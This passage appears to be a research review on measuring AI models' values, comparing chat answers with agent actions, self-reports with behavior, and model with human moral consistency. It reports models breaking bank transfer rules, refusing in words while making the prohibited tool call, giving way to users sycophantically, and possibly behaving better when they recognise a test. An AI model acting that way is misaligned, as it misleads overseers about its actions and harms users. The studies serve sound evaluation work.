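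The psychologists also checked the scoring. Six read 240 of the model solutions without labels, and their majority vote matched the intended value in 95% of cases. Three others scored 100 agent records, and their scores correlated at .91 with DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek sometimes gave full marks for partial success. These three used the same scoring guides as DeepSeek, so their agreement shows that DeepSeek applies the guides as people do, but not that the guides measure the right thing. A separate audit of 300 records is more reassuring on that point, because people's overall judgments of which value the agent favored matched the guides' results 91% of the time.

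### What the agents had in common

Dong and colleagues first ran 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in ReAct, a simple harness that alternates between reasoning and action. The models ranked many values similarly. For example, 13 of the 14 models put privacy last or second to last in a list of 14 everyday values.

The researchers attribute this to a value profile that the models share, but the tasks could also produce it. If it is hard to earn points for privacy while finishing the job, every model will score low on privacy. Comparing models on the same value avoids this problem, because they all face the same tasks.

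The published scores also provide a test of whether honesty behaves like a trait in agents. Two of the value systems include a value close to honesty, called "honest" in one and "sincerity" in the other, and each was measured with different tasks. Across the 14 models, the two sets of scores correlate at .59, so models that scored higher on one value tended to score higher on the other. The correlation falls to .40 without Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came first on both. With so few models, this is encouraging but weak evidence that honesty is a general disposition.

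### From multiple choice to action

Dong and colleagues compared chat with action by giving four models the same items from two value systems, once as multiple-choice questions and once as tasks. They call the differences in the models' priorities striking. But the multiple-choice questions show both options, while the tasks hide the conflict, so a model could choose differently in a task because it overlooked the conflict.

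To argue that agent values and chat values are not the same thing, the researchers also prove mathematically that the two profiles are identical exactly when chat and action produce the same distribution of evidence about values. This is close to a definition. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't imply that the profiles must differ, so only the experiment can show whether they do.

### Changing the harness

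The researchers also ran three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, in other harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw. For each of 93 combinations of model and value, they compared the model's highest and lowest scores across harnesses. The gap exceeded 1 point in 74% of combinations and 2 points in 26%. Scores from repeated runs of the same setup had an average standard deviation of 0.31, which would typically produce a gap of only about half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the difference between harnesses.

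Dong and colleagues conclude that the harness matters about as much as the model family, because the 14 models' average scores differed by only .33 to 1.25 points. But they are comparing the harness's effect on single values with differences between models' averages over many values, where highs and lows cancel out. Models differed far more on single values. For respect for authority, for example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.09 and Grok 4.20 scored 7.80.

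The researchers' published scores for Schwartz's ten values allow a fairer comparison. In OpenClaw, the three models differed by an average of .95 points per value. Moving a model between OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code changed its scores by an average of .67 to .95 points, depending on the model. This leaves out ReAct, where they tested 29 values from the same system and may have used different tasks. The conclusion therefore roughly holds, at least for these models and values.

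All ten of Claude's scores were higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, but its priorities barely changed, with the two profiles correlating at .98. In the terms used for the three invented models, Claude lacked mean-level consistency but had excellent profile consistency. However, Claude's profile in OpenClaw also correlates at .85 with GPT-5.4's, so part of this profile consistency probably comes from the tasks.

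The same harness could also shift two models' scores in opposite directions. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 and raised Kimi's from 4.18 to 7.67. If the harness's effect really depends on the model, a developer can't measure the shift in one model and use it to correct another's score. But six of the ten combinations of model and harness had the same closed-mindedness score, 6.0. That would be surprising if each score averaged many varied tasks, so a few tasks may account for the reversal.

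### Adding a skill

A skill is a file of instructions that the harness makes available to the model. Dong and colleagues wrote skills that told each model to rank five moral values in an order very different from its usual one, and explained how to settle conflicts between them. With their best harnesses, the models put an average of 3.7 of the five values in the requested place. GPT-5.4 in Codex got all five right. With an instruction in an ordinary prompt, the average was only 1.3, barely above the 1 expected from a random order.

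The comparison favors skills, because the researchers took each model's best skill result from several harnesses but tested the prompt only with ReAct. Still, the skills clearly worked, which makes trained values harder to measure. Like a persona prompt, a skill can determine the measured ranking, so a tester needs to know what instructions the harness supplied.

### Identical prompts, with and without tools

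*Agent-ValueBench* changed both the format of the question and the model's ability to act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) kept the prompt the same. Two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, were told that a bank limited transfers to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums to get around the limit. In one condition, the models could only write text. In the other two, they had a transfer tool, and the software allowed prohibited transfers in one condition and blocked them in the other. Each model received 50 requests of each of five kinds in each condition, for 1,500 runs in all.

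| Kind of request | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | none reported | 0% |
| Presents the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The percentages are violation rates. Llama never broke the rules in text. When the request described an emergency, Mistral broke them as often in text as with tools, so the abstract is wrong to describe both models as perfectly compliant without tools.

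The increases elsewhere are large, but they compare different acts. A violation is a prohibited transfer when the model has tools and advice that breaks the rules when it doesn't. A model without tools can truthfully reply "I cannot transfer $2,000" whatever its values are. A better control would be to ask the text-only model to write the exact transfer order for a clerk to carry out.

Yu and colleagues also stress that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the runs that required arithmetic but completed them in only 41%. They take this as a sign that blocking hides a model's bad intentions. A simpler explanation is that blocking was active in half of the 100 runs and prevented Llama from completing any violation in them. If Llama attempted violations equally often with and without blocking, it would complete exactly half of them. The researchers are still right that testers should count blocked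 attempts, because counting only completed transfers would have given every blocked run a perfect score.

### Refusing in words while acting

Yu and colleagues mention, but don't count, cases in which a model's wording resembled a refusal while it made a prohibited tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted such cases in *Mind the GAP*. All six models they tested sometimes refused a harmful request in text and carried it out with a tool in the same response. This happened 219 times even when the instructions emphasized safety. An overseer who read only the text would have recorded each of these responses as a refusal.

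*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same split in open-weight models, and also tested whether training models on written refusals would stop them from making the calls. In a small pilot, the training carried over somewhat to tool use in three combinations of model and training method, without loss of the harmless behavior tested. But two other models stopped using tools even for harmless requests, so developers can't assume that training a model's written responses will correct its actions.

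Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to a separate run with tools. They gave five open models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and used fixed rules to detect unsafe calls, such as a transaction without the required approval. Qwen3 14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat but made an unsafe call in 52% of the matching runs with tools. Command R 7B refused 67% in chat and made an unsafe call in 10% of the matching runs.

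The requests with tools were also worded differently and named specific tools, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the gap to the tools alone. Rewording might have eliminated some refusals in chat too. The study includes two wordings of each request, so comparing the chat refusals between them would show how much of the gap comes from ordinary sensitivity to phrasing.

### Priorities over long runs

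An agent might follow a priority at the start of a task and abandon it later. Kovač and colleagues found a similar change in conversation: as exchanges grew longer, role-played characters drifted toward the same values. The agent experiments above can't detect drift, because *Agent-ValueBench* allows up to 50 steps but scores each value only once for the whole record, and Gupta and colleagues score tool calls without executing them.

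Counting the runs that contain a violation is a poor way to look for drift, because longer runs give an agent more chances to break a rule even if its behavior doesn't change. If an agent has a constant 1% chance of breaking a rule at each decision, about 10% of runs with ten decisions will contain a violation, and so will 63% of runs with a hundred. A better way is to place the same decision early in some runs and late in others, at random, and compare the violation rates.

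If the rate is worse late in a long task, the next step is to check which instructions are still in the model's context. The harness may have shortened the task history and dropped one, such as "never share medical records". If repeating the instruction restores the earlier rate, the agent had probably lost track of it. A trained value doesn't depend on an instruction staying in the prompt, so developers should test trained priorities separately from those assigned in the prompt.

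### Four explanations for a difference

A model that protects privacy in chat but not as an agent may have different values in the two settings. It may also have failed to detect the conflict between the task and privacy, lacked the skill to finish the task without exposing private data, or treated one of the settings as a test.

To test whether a model's values differ between chatbot and agent, a researcher could stop an agent just before a decision and give the record up to that point to two copies of the model. One copy would act, and the other would write which action should come next. Both would have the same information, so a difference between them would be harder to attribute to the task. None of these studies did this, though Yu and colleagues came close by using identical prompts.

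To test whether a model failed to notice the relevant facts, researchers can point them out in half of the runs, for example by stating that a patient has not agreed to share her records. Gupta and colleagues similarly added safety reminders, which cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A reminder also tells the model what to do, so the model may have improved because it followed the instruction rather than because it noticed more. Dong and colleagues' scoring guides cover both what an agent attends to and what it does, and reporting those parts separately would help identify failures to notice.

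To check for differences in skill, the researcher needs a matching task that uses the same tools but involves no conflict. Gupta and colleagues included harmless requests, and Command R used a tool for only 40% of them, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls therefore partly reflects how seldom it uses tools. In *Agent-ValueBench*, a weak agent can score low on both competing values, which may be why the small Qwen3 30B had the lowest average in three of the four value systems that the researchers highlight. GPT-5.4 could follow a completely different order of values when instructed to in the skill files, so its usual order probably wasn't due to a lack of ability.

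If an agent behaves well because it recognizes a test, the measured gap between chat and action will be smaller than the gap its users encounter. Researchers can control for this by varying how realistic the setting looks and recording whether the model mentions being tested, as Anthropic did in the blackmail study. Dong, Yu, Gupta and their colleagues report no such control. Psychologists rated the realism of the study's tasks at 4.2 out of 5, but a model may not find them as plausible.

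## What models say they will do and what they do

Asking a model how it would behave takes one prompt, while testing an agent takes simulated companies, working tools and a way to score long records of what it did. If the model's answers were accurate, a developer could check a trained value in thousands of situations with little effort. But a model can refuse a request in words and make the prohibited tool call in the same response. Researchers have therefore tested how well models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior.

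### Coherent answers that predicted little

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first gave language models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behavior and pursue goals. Post-trained models scored higher than base models on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their Big Five scores varied 40% less. The relationships between their traits also mostly resembled those in people.

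The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earned points and others lost them.
- To measure sycophancy, the researchers had the model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether it switched.
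- To measure honesty, they asked factual questions and checked whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review.
- To measure implicit bias, they had the model match positive and negative words with social groups, such as typically Black and typically White names.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction psychologists have found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on their sycophancy.

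Given these results, developers should not use a Big Five questionnaire as a safety test, but the results are weaker evidence that models describe themselves wrongly. For each model, the researchers correlated questionnaire scores with behavior across three sets of standing instructions, three temperatures and three repeats. Suppose a model describes itself as cautious in all 27 runs and turns over few cards in all of them. Its description is accurate, but the correlation will be close to zero because the little variation between runs is mostly chance.

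### Questions about a specific act

The same team, with one new member, later argued in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) that Big Five questionnaires were the wrong instrument. Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, they noted, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. They turned to the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, people act on intentions, which they form from their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Questionnaires based on the theory specify the action, its target, the context and the time. For example, respondents might say whether they intend to walk to work every day next week, rather than whether they are active people.

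In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about .47. In Rosenthal and Rubin's display, that corresponds to predicting behavior correctly for 73.5% of people, compared with 60% for a correlation of .20.

Aggregation helps explain the difference. If single acts correlate at r, they share only that proportion of their variance, so even a perfect measure of what they share correlates with any one act at only √r. For Hartshorne and May's correlation of .20, this ceiling is .45. A questionnaire that correlates at .50 with the shared part would therefore correlate with a single act at .50 × .45, or about .22. A question about the act itself can exceed the ceiling because it can also measure what is specific to that act. But the answer may predict other acts poorly, so a developer who relies on such questions has to ask a new one for every situation.

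### Statement and act in one conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task. For each task, they wrote questions about two policies, such as using independent judgment and deferring to others when uncertain. The model rated one policy and then performed the task in the same conversation, with no instruction to be consistent. The researchers repeated this in 27 settings for each policy and correlated the ratings with how closely the model's behavior followed the policy.

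The average correlation was .25, or .40 without the implicit-bias task. In the same design, the best Big Five traits reached only .06 or .07 on the other three tasks. Of the 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, 3 were significant, no more than would be expected by chance.

The correlation varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of .75 and Qwen3 235B had .72, but Microsoft's Phi-4 had −.11 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −.53. A questionnaire that works for one Claude model may therefore not work for another.

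The table gives the results by task, including those from separate conversations. The last two columns show how well ratings and behavior in one conversation matched those in the other.

| | Rating and act, same conversation | Rating and act, separate conversations | Ratings across conversations | Acts across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
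| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

Kocielnik and colleagues count the negative correlations for implicit bias as a success for the theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The models behaved nearly the same way on this task in both conversations. A simpler explanation is that they endorsed unbiased judgment but made stereotyped associations whatever the questions, which would make the correlation negative without any effort at suppression. Under either explanation, a tester who relied on the models' stated intentions would have been misled.

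### Statement and act in separate conversations

When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, the model's ratings are part of the prompt for the task. The model may then act consistently only because it is continuing a text in which it has just endorsed a policy. If a stable disposition underlies both the ratings and the behavior, the ratings should still predict the behavior when the task is given in a separate conversation. Separate conversations are also closer to ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot about its intentions before asking for help.

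The sycophancy results depended heavily on whether the models answered the questionnaire first. After answering its questions about independent judgment, they almost never switched to the other opinion. When they did the task in a separate conversation, several models switched 75% to 100% of the time, with the sharpest reversals in Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The questionnaire had worked like an instruction, so a tester who always gave it first would have wrongly concluded that these models resist social pressure.

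Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a significantly positive correlation across tasks when the conversations were separate. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. The correlation for honesty seems to have held up best, averaging .53, but most of that average comes from three models with correlations of .86 to .97. Seven of the other eight were at .15 or below, so the typical model's ratings predicted little. "Honesty" here means well-calibrated confidence, which is narrower than whether a model deceives its users.

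Even the high correlations rest on less evidence than they seem to. Suppose a model rates independence above deference in all 27 settings and keeps its own answer in all of them. Across the 54 observations, the correlation between rating and behavior is close to +1. If the model always defers instead, the correlation is close to −1. In both cases the researchers have effectively made one comparison, between one preference and one habit. They checked for this problem in the single-conversation data by testing whether a larger difference between a model's two ratings went with a larger difference in its behavior. In this test, the correlation rose from .22 to .46 for risk-taking but fell from .47 to −.02 for sycophancy.

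Saying that the models reached the human level is misleading, because the human figure of .47 compares people with one another, while these correlations compare settings of one model. People also usually act some time after they state an intention, without the questionnaire in front of them, so the results from separate conversations are the fairer comparison.

Comparing the 11 models with one another would be closer to the human studies, but 11 is a very small sample. In the single-conversation data, models with stronger intentions were somewhat more likely to act on them in the card game, but the other tasks showed no clear relationship. Neuroticism, a broad trait, predicted behavior better. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks, with a standardized coefficient of .63. This was one of eight combinations of trait and task, so the result needs repeating with more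 models.

### Why personas did not help

A model given no character description may have little to keep its answers consistent between conversations, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the test with 30 characters who differed in background, occupation and personality. The ratings became more consistent across conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But no model that had lacked a positive correlation between ratings and behavior gained one, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

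A likely reason is that a character description helps a model answer questions about itself but may have no bearing on the task. A model told to be a careful accountant can rate itself as very cautious in every conversation. In a card game, it still has to work out how many cards a careful accountant would turn over, and it may play as it would have without the description. A company that gives its chatbot a personality should therefore not expect the chatbot's self-description to show how the personality has changed its behavior.

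### From statement through reasoning to advice

If models fail to act on their stated values because they answer too quickly, reasoning before answering should help. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, using 4,941 requests for advice on personal, ethical and social dilemmas. For each request, the model first stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of Schwartz's ten values. In separate tasks, it answered the user directly, or wrote out four steps of reasoning first. Two other models then identified the values in each text and labeled its stance on them.

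The alignment rate measures how well the labels for a model's advice match the labels it stated. For each label, the researchers calculate an F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the number of times the label appears in the two lists together. If a model says it should encourage five values and its advice encourages three, including two of those five, the score for "encourage" is (2 × 2)/(5 + 3), or .50. The alignment rate averages the scores for the three labels.

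| | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .453 | .415 | .303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .477 | .498 | .307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .477 | .432 | .284 |
| Qwen3 8B | .442 | .399 | .302 |

These figures come from 500 of the dilemmas. Reasoning lowered the rate by a small but statistically significant amount in three of the four models and raised it in the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues describe the declines as pseudo-deliberation, meaning principled reasoning without matching behavior. The study prompted the models to reason in a fixed format, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

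The low rates partly reflect what the advice leaves out. The researchers treat a value that the advice doesn't mention as neutral, so a model loses points if it says five values matter and then gives short advice about two of them. A second measure, alignment distance, suggests that omission is common. It scores "encourage" as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "discourage" as −1, adds up the differences over the ten values and divides by 20, the largest possible total. GPT-4o's average for direct answers was .1685, or a total difference of about 3.4. Three or four values going from encouraged to unmentioned would produce roughly that total, although a single value going from encouraged to discouraged would add two by itself.

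Rakshit and colleagues followed each value from the reasoning into the advice to see which ones were lost. Suppose achievement appears in the reasoning for 100 dilemmas and in the advice for 40 of them. Its survival rate is 40% and its suppression rate 60%. If it also appears in the advice for 20 of the 400 dilemmas where it was absent from the reasoning, its emergence rate is 5%. In GPT-4o, stimulation, power and achievement had high suppression rates, while security and universalism survived more often.

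The researchers suggest that some values in a model's reasoning are missing from its advice because post-training favors socially acceptable answers. This may be right, but good deliberation can also have this result. Someone who considers how a decision will affect her status, and concludes that a friend's safety matters more, has no reason to mention status in her advice. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether the value was rejected or endorsed in the reasoning before it was left out of the advice.

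Rakshit and colleagues also tried to close the gap. Having other models revise GPT-4o's reasoning raised the alignment rate only from .432 to .444, while having them rewrite the final advice raised it from .451 to .577. The rewriting system identified values with the same method as the final scoring, which favors it, but people who compared the texts blind also judged that the rewritten advice better matched the stated values in about two-thirds of the cases where they had a preference. They did not judge which text gave the user better advice.

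### Preferences and effort

Researchers can compensate for the lack of variation within one model by varying the things it has preferences about. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five frontier models from two unnamed companies ranked 72 entities that might receive donations. Rankings from pairwise choices correlated at .91 or more with rankings the models gave directly. The researchers then tested how each model behaved toward the same entities in separate queries.

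The models' advice closely followed their preferences. When they were asked which of two entities the user should donate to, their answers correlated with their preference rankings at .94 to .98. All five models also refused more often to advise on entities they ranked low. They therefore passed the separate-conversation test that most of the models tested by Kocielnik and colleagues failed. However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

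A more demanding test is whether models put more effort into tasks that benefit entities they prefer. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, the rank correlation between preference and accuracy was .64. This measures how consistently accuracy rose with preference, not by how much, and accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred entities.

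The models also did longer tasks with software tools to benefit their five most and five least preferred entities. Slama and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups, but warn that they could have missed small ones. Each model made 1,325 attempts per group at general assistant tasks and 400 at hacking challenges. If a model succeeded about half the time and the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference in success rates between the groups would be about 4 percentage points for the assistant tasks and 7 for the hacking challenges. An effect as small as the one on the reading questions would be too small to detect.

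Other research suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task did depend on who would receive the donation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), by contrast, reports a gap between utility and behavior, even though utilities fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of their other choices between outcomes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences from direct questions with choices in the last round of strategic games, when there are no later moves to plan for. Predictions based on the direct questions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff.

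### Which of them is the model's value?

If a model says it will do one thing and then does another, the same priority didn't determine both, but we can't tell from the mismatch whether the statement or the action reflects the model's value.

Sometimes what a model does is better evidence of its values than what it says. A model that endorses independent judgment but gives in to most users who disagree with it is sycophantic, whatever it writes about itself. In other cases, the statement may be accurate, and the model may act differently because of another value. A model that prefers one charity but works equally hard for another may be putting helpfulness to the user first, as its developer intended. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences in this way. A model can also fail to act on a value because it lacks the ability, as when it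 endorses calibrated confidence but can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

Economists often infer preferences from choices alone. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues apply this idea to models by asking for both a decision and the probabilities behind it. For example, if a model puts the chance of a disease at 10% and still recommends treatment, its choice implies that missing the disease is at least nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Asking for the probabilities helps separate what the model values from what it predicts. But the inferred ratio may change with the task, as the exchange rates between outcomes did.

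A developer would learn more about the gap between a model's statements and its behavior by changing one of them than by only observing both. The developer could train the model to endorse independent judgment more strongly, using only questions about the model itself, and then measure sycophancy in new conversations. If the model gives in to users as often as before, the training has changed only how it describes itself. If it gives in less often, its statements and behavior probably depend on something in common.

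For everyday testing, it would be simpler to ask the model for a number. A tester could ask how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objects, then count how often it does so in new conversations. If the model predicts 5% and the rate turns out to be 60%, the gap is 55 percentage points. Measuring this gap requires neither a second model nor any variation between settings. A model that correctly predicts 60% would have no gap but would still be sycophantic, so the tester should score the accuracy of the prediction separately from the behavior.

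## How consistent people are on the same kinds of question

A model whose answers change with the wording, language or task may still be as consistent as the people who would otherwise give the advice. People are often inconsistent too. Moore and colleagues tested 165 Americans, many of whom gave conflicting answers, and people's intentions correlate with their behavior at only about .47. To compare a model with people, a tester needs to know how often each changes an answer when the same question is repeated unchanged and when only its presentation changes.

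### The same people a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

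The two sets of ratings correlated at .66 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from .58 to .72. An earlier study that left at least eight days between ratings found the same correlation. But a correlation doesn't show how many people changed sides. In this study, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favoring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The ratings that crossed moved substantially, by an average of 3.6 points.

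The correlations for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with general moral statements, are similar to those for dilemmas about sacrificing people. One study found correlations of .68 to .82 for the questionnaire's five scales, and another found .46 to .75. The comparison is useful because the dilemmas are meant to be hard, so they might exaggerate how unstable moral judgments are. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that good reasons could not easily explain why people's judgments changed.

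### When only the wording changes

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% picked the certain program. A second group read that 400 people would die under the certain program, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

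Most framing effects are much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. When one group saw the positive wording and another saw the negative, their ratings differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish results that show an effect reduced this to 0.22. At that size, the ratings of two people picked at random, one from each group, would differ in the expected direction about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

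A difference between groups doesn't tell us how many people the wording would sway. In the disease problem, the difference is 50 percentage points. If everyone who switched did so in the same direction, 50% of people would choose differently in the two versions. But the results would be the same if 72% switched from the certain program to the gamble and 22% switched the other way, for a total of 94%. McDonald and colleagues criticize an earlier review for overlooking this when it concluded that about 80% of people's moral intuitions stay the same when the framing changes.

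To find out how many people change their answers, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis did this. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did it for four types of framing and concluded that their results strengthened the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments.

People's judgments also shift with language. A meta-analysis of 9,672 participants, *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), found that people lean slightly more toward the greater good (by 0.23 standard deviations) when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. A model that shifts a little between languages is therefore not unusual by human standards, though the causes may differ.

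One explanation for such results is that people often have no ready-made preference to report. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people would choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. They later argued that people partly construct their preferences when asked, and that the way of asking affects the result. Khan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models after GPT-4o ranked countries on one scale but declined to on another. Still, people don't construct their answers from nothing, since 75% of the ratings in the study of six dilemmas stayed on the same side of the scale, or at its midpoint, a week later.

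### The same dilemmas for people and models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave people and 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. The first spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes. The second described suffering vividly, such as the hostages' screams. The third replaced the strangers with someone close to the reader, such as "your family".

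The models answered 302 dilemmas and their variations, 60 times each. The human survey covered 132 people and 20 of the dilemmas. The N=20 label on the human results refers to dilemmas, not people. For each version of a dilemma, the researchers calculated the share of people who chose to break the rule, then averaged the changes in that share over the 20 dilemmas. The table shows these changes in percentage points. For a closer comparison, the model figures are averages over the four moral rules in the human survey.

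| Added detail | People (95% interval) | 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | +8.3 (4 to 13) | +9.5 |
| Vivid suffering | +10.5 (4 to 18) | +7.4 |
| Someone close | +12.2 (5 to 19) | +5.8 |

All three details made both people and models more willing to break the rule. Sauter and Schirmer stress that people responded most strongly to relationships, while most models responded most strongly to consequences. This difference may be real, but the survey is too small to establish it, because every average for the models falls within the human interval.

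They also compared the sizes of the shifts dilemma by dilemma. The correlations between people and individual models ranged from −.33 to .61, and models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not reliably shift as people did. These correlations are hard to interpret because only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma. The standard error of the human shift in any one dilemma is therefore about 12 percentage points, as large as the shifts themselves, so even a model that responded exactly as people do could have a low correlation.

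The shifts do not measure inconsistency either. Many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers, so someone who would kill the gang's leader only to save their family may be applying the same values in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that the study also had no control in which the added detail was morally irrelevant.

Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, and the researchers pooled all the answers as if they came from a single respondent. This makes disagreement between people look like uncertainty within one person. Suppose 60 people out of 100 would always kill the gang's leader and the other 40 never would. Each person is consistent, but the pooled respondent kills the leader 60% of the time. A model that also does so 60% of the time would give opposite answers in 48% of pairs of conversations (2 × .6 × .4).

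### A stronger preference for doing nothing

A model can be biased without contradicting itself. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting.

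Cheung and colleagues found this bias again in a second study, with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share. These models' advice could therefore depend on whether the question was about acting or about refraining from the same act. Asking both kinds of question separates the two biases, as with reverse-keyed items in personality questionnaires.

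### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

The excess flip rate is the share of answers that change when a question is reworded, minus the share that change when the identical question is repeated. Suppose people change 28% of their answers after rewording and 20% after repetition, while a model changes 15% and 2%. The excess flip rate is then 8 percentage points for people and 13 for the model. By this measure, the wording affects the model more, even though the model changes fewer answers overall.

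The subtraction is a good first step, but it favors respondents who often change their answers by chance. When the wording would have reversed someone's answer, chance sometimes reverses it back, and the tester sees no change. If chance reverses a yes-or-no answer with probability n, and the wording would reverse a share f of answers, then:

observed rate = f × (1 − n) + (1 − f) × n

f = (observed rate − n) ÷ (1 − 2n)

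f is .08/.60, or 13.3%, for the people and .13/.96, or 13.5%, for the model, so the wording may sway both about equally. This correction assumes that chance affects every answer equally, which is rarely true, so a tester should also report the two original rates.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, published enough data to estimate an excess for real models. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Some rewrites made surface edits, such as changing a trivial detail. Others added a persuasive cue, such as a claim that everyone agrees with the narrator. Still others retold the story from a new point of view, either in the third person or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases. Four other models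 made 129,156 judgments of who was at fault. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

| | Three runs on the original disagree | Surface edit | Persuasive cue | New point of view | Estimated excess, new point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 15 to 16 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 19 to 21 points |
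| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 18 to 23 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 24 to 27 points |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 19 to 22 points |

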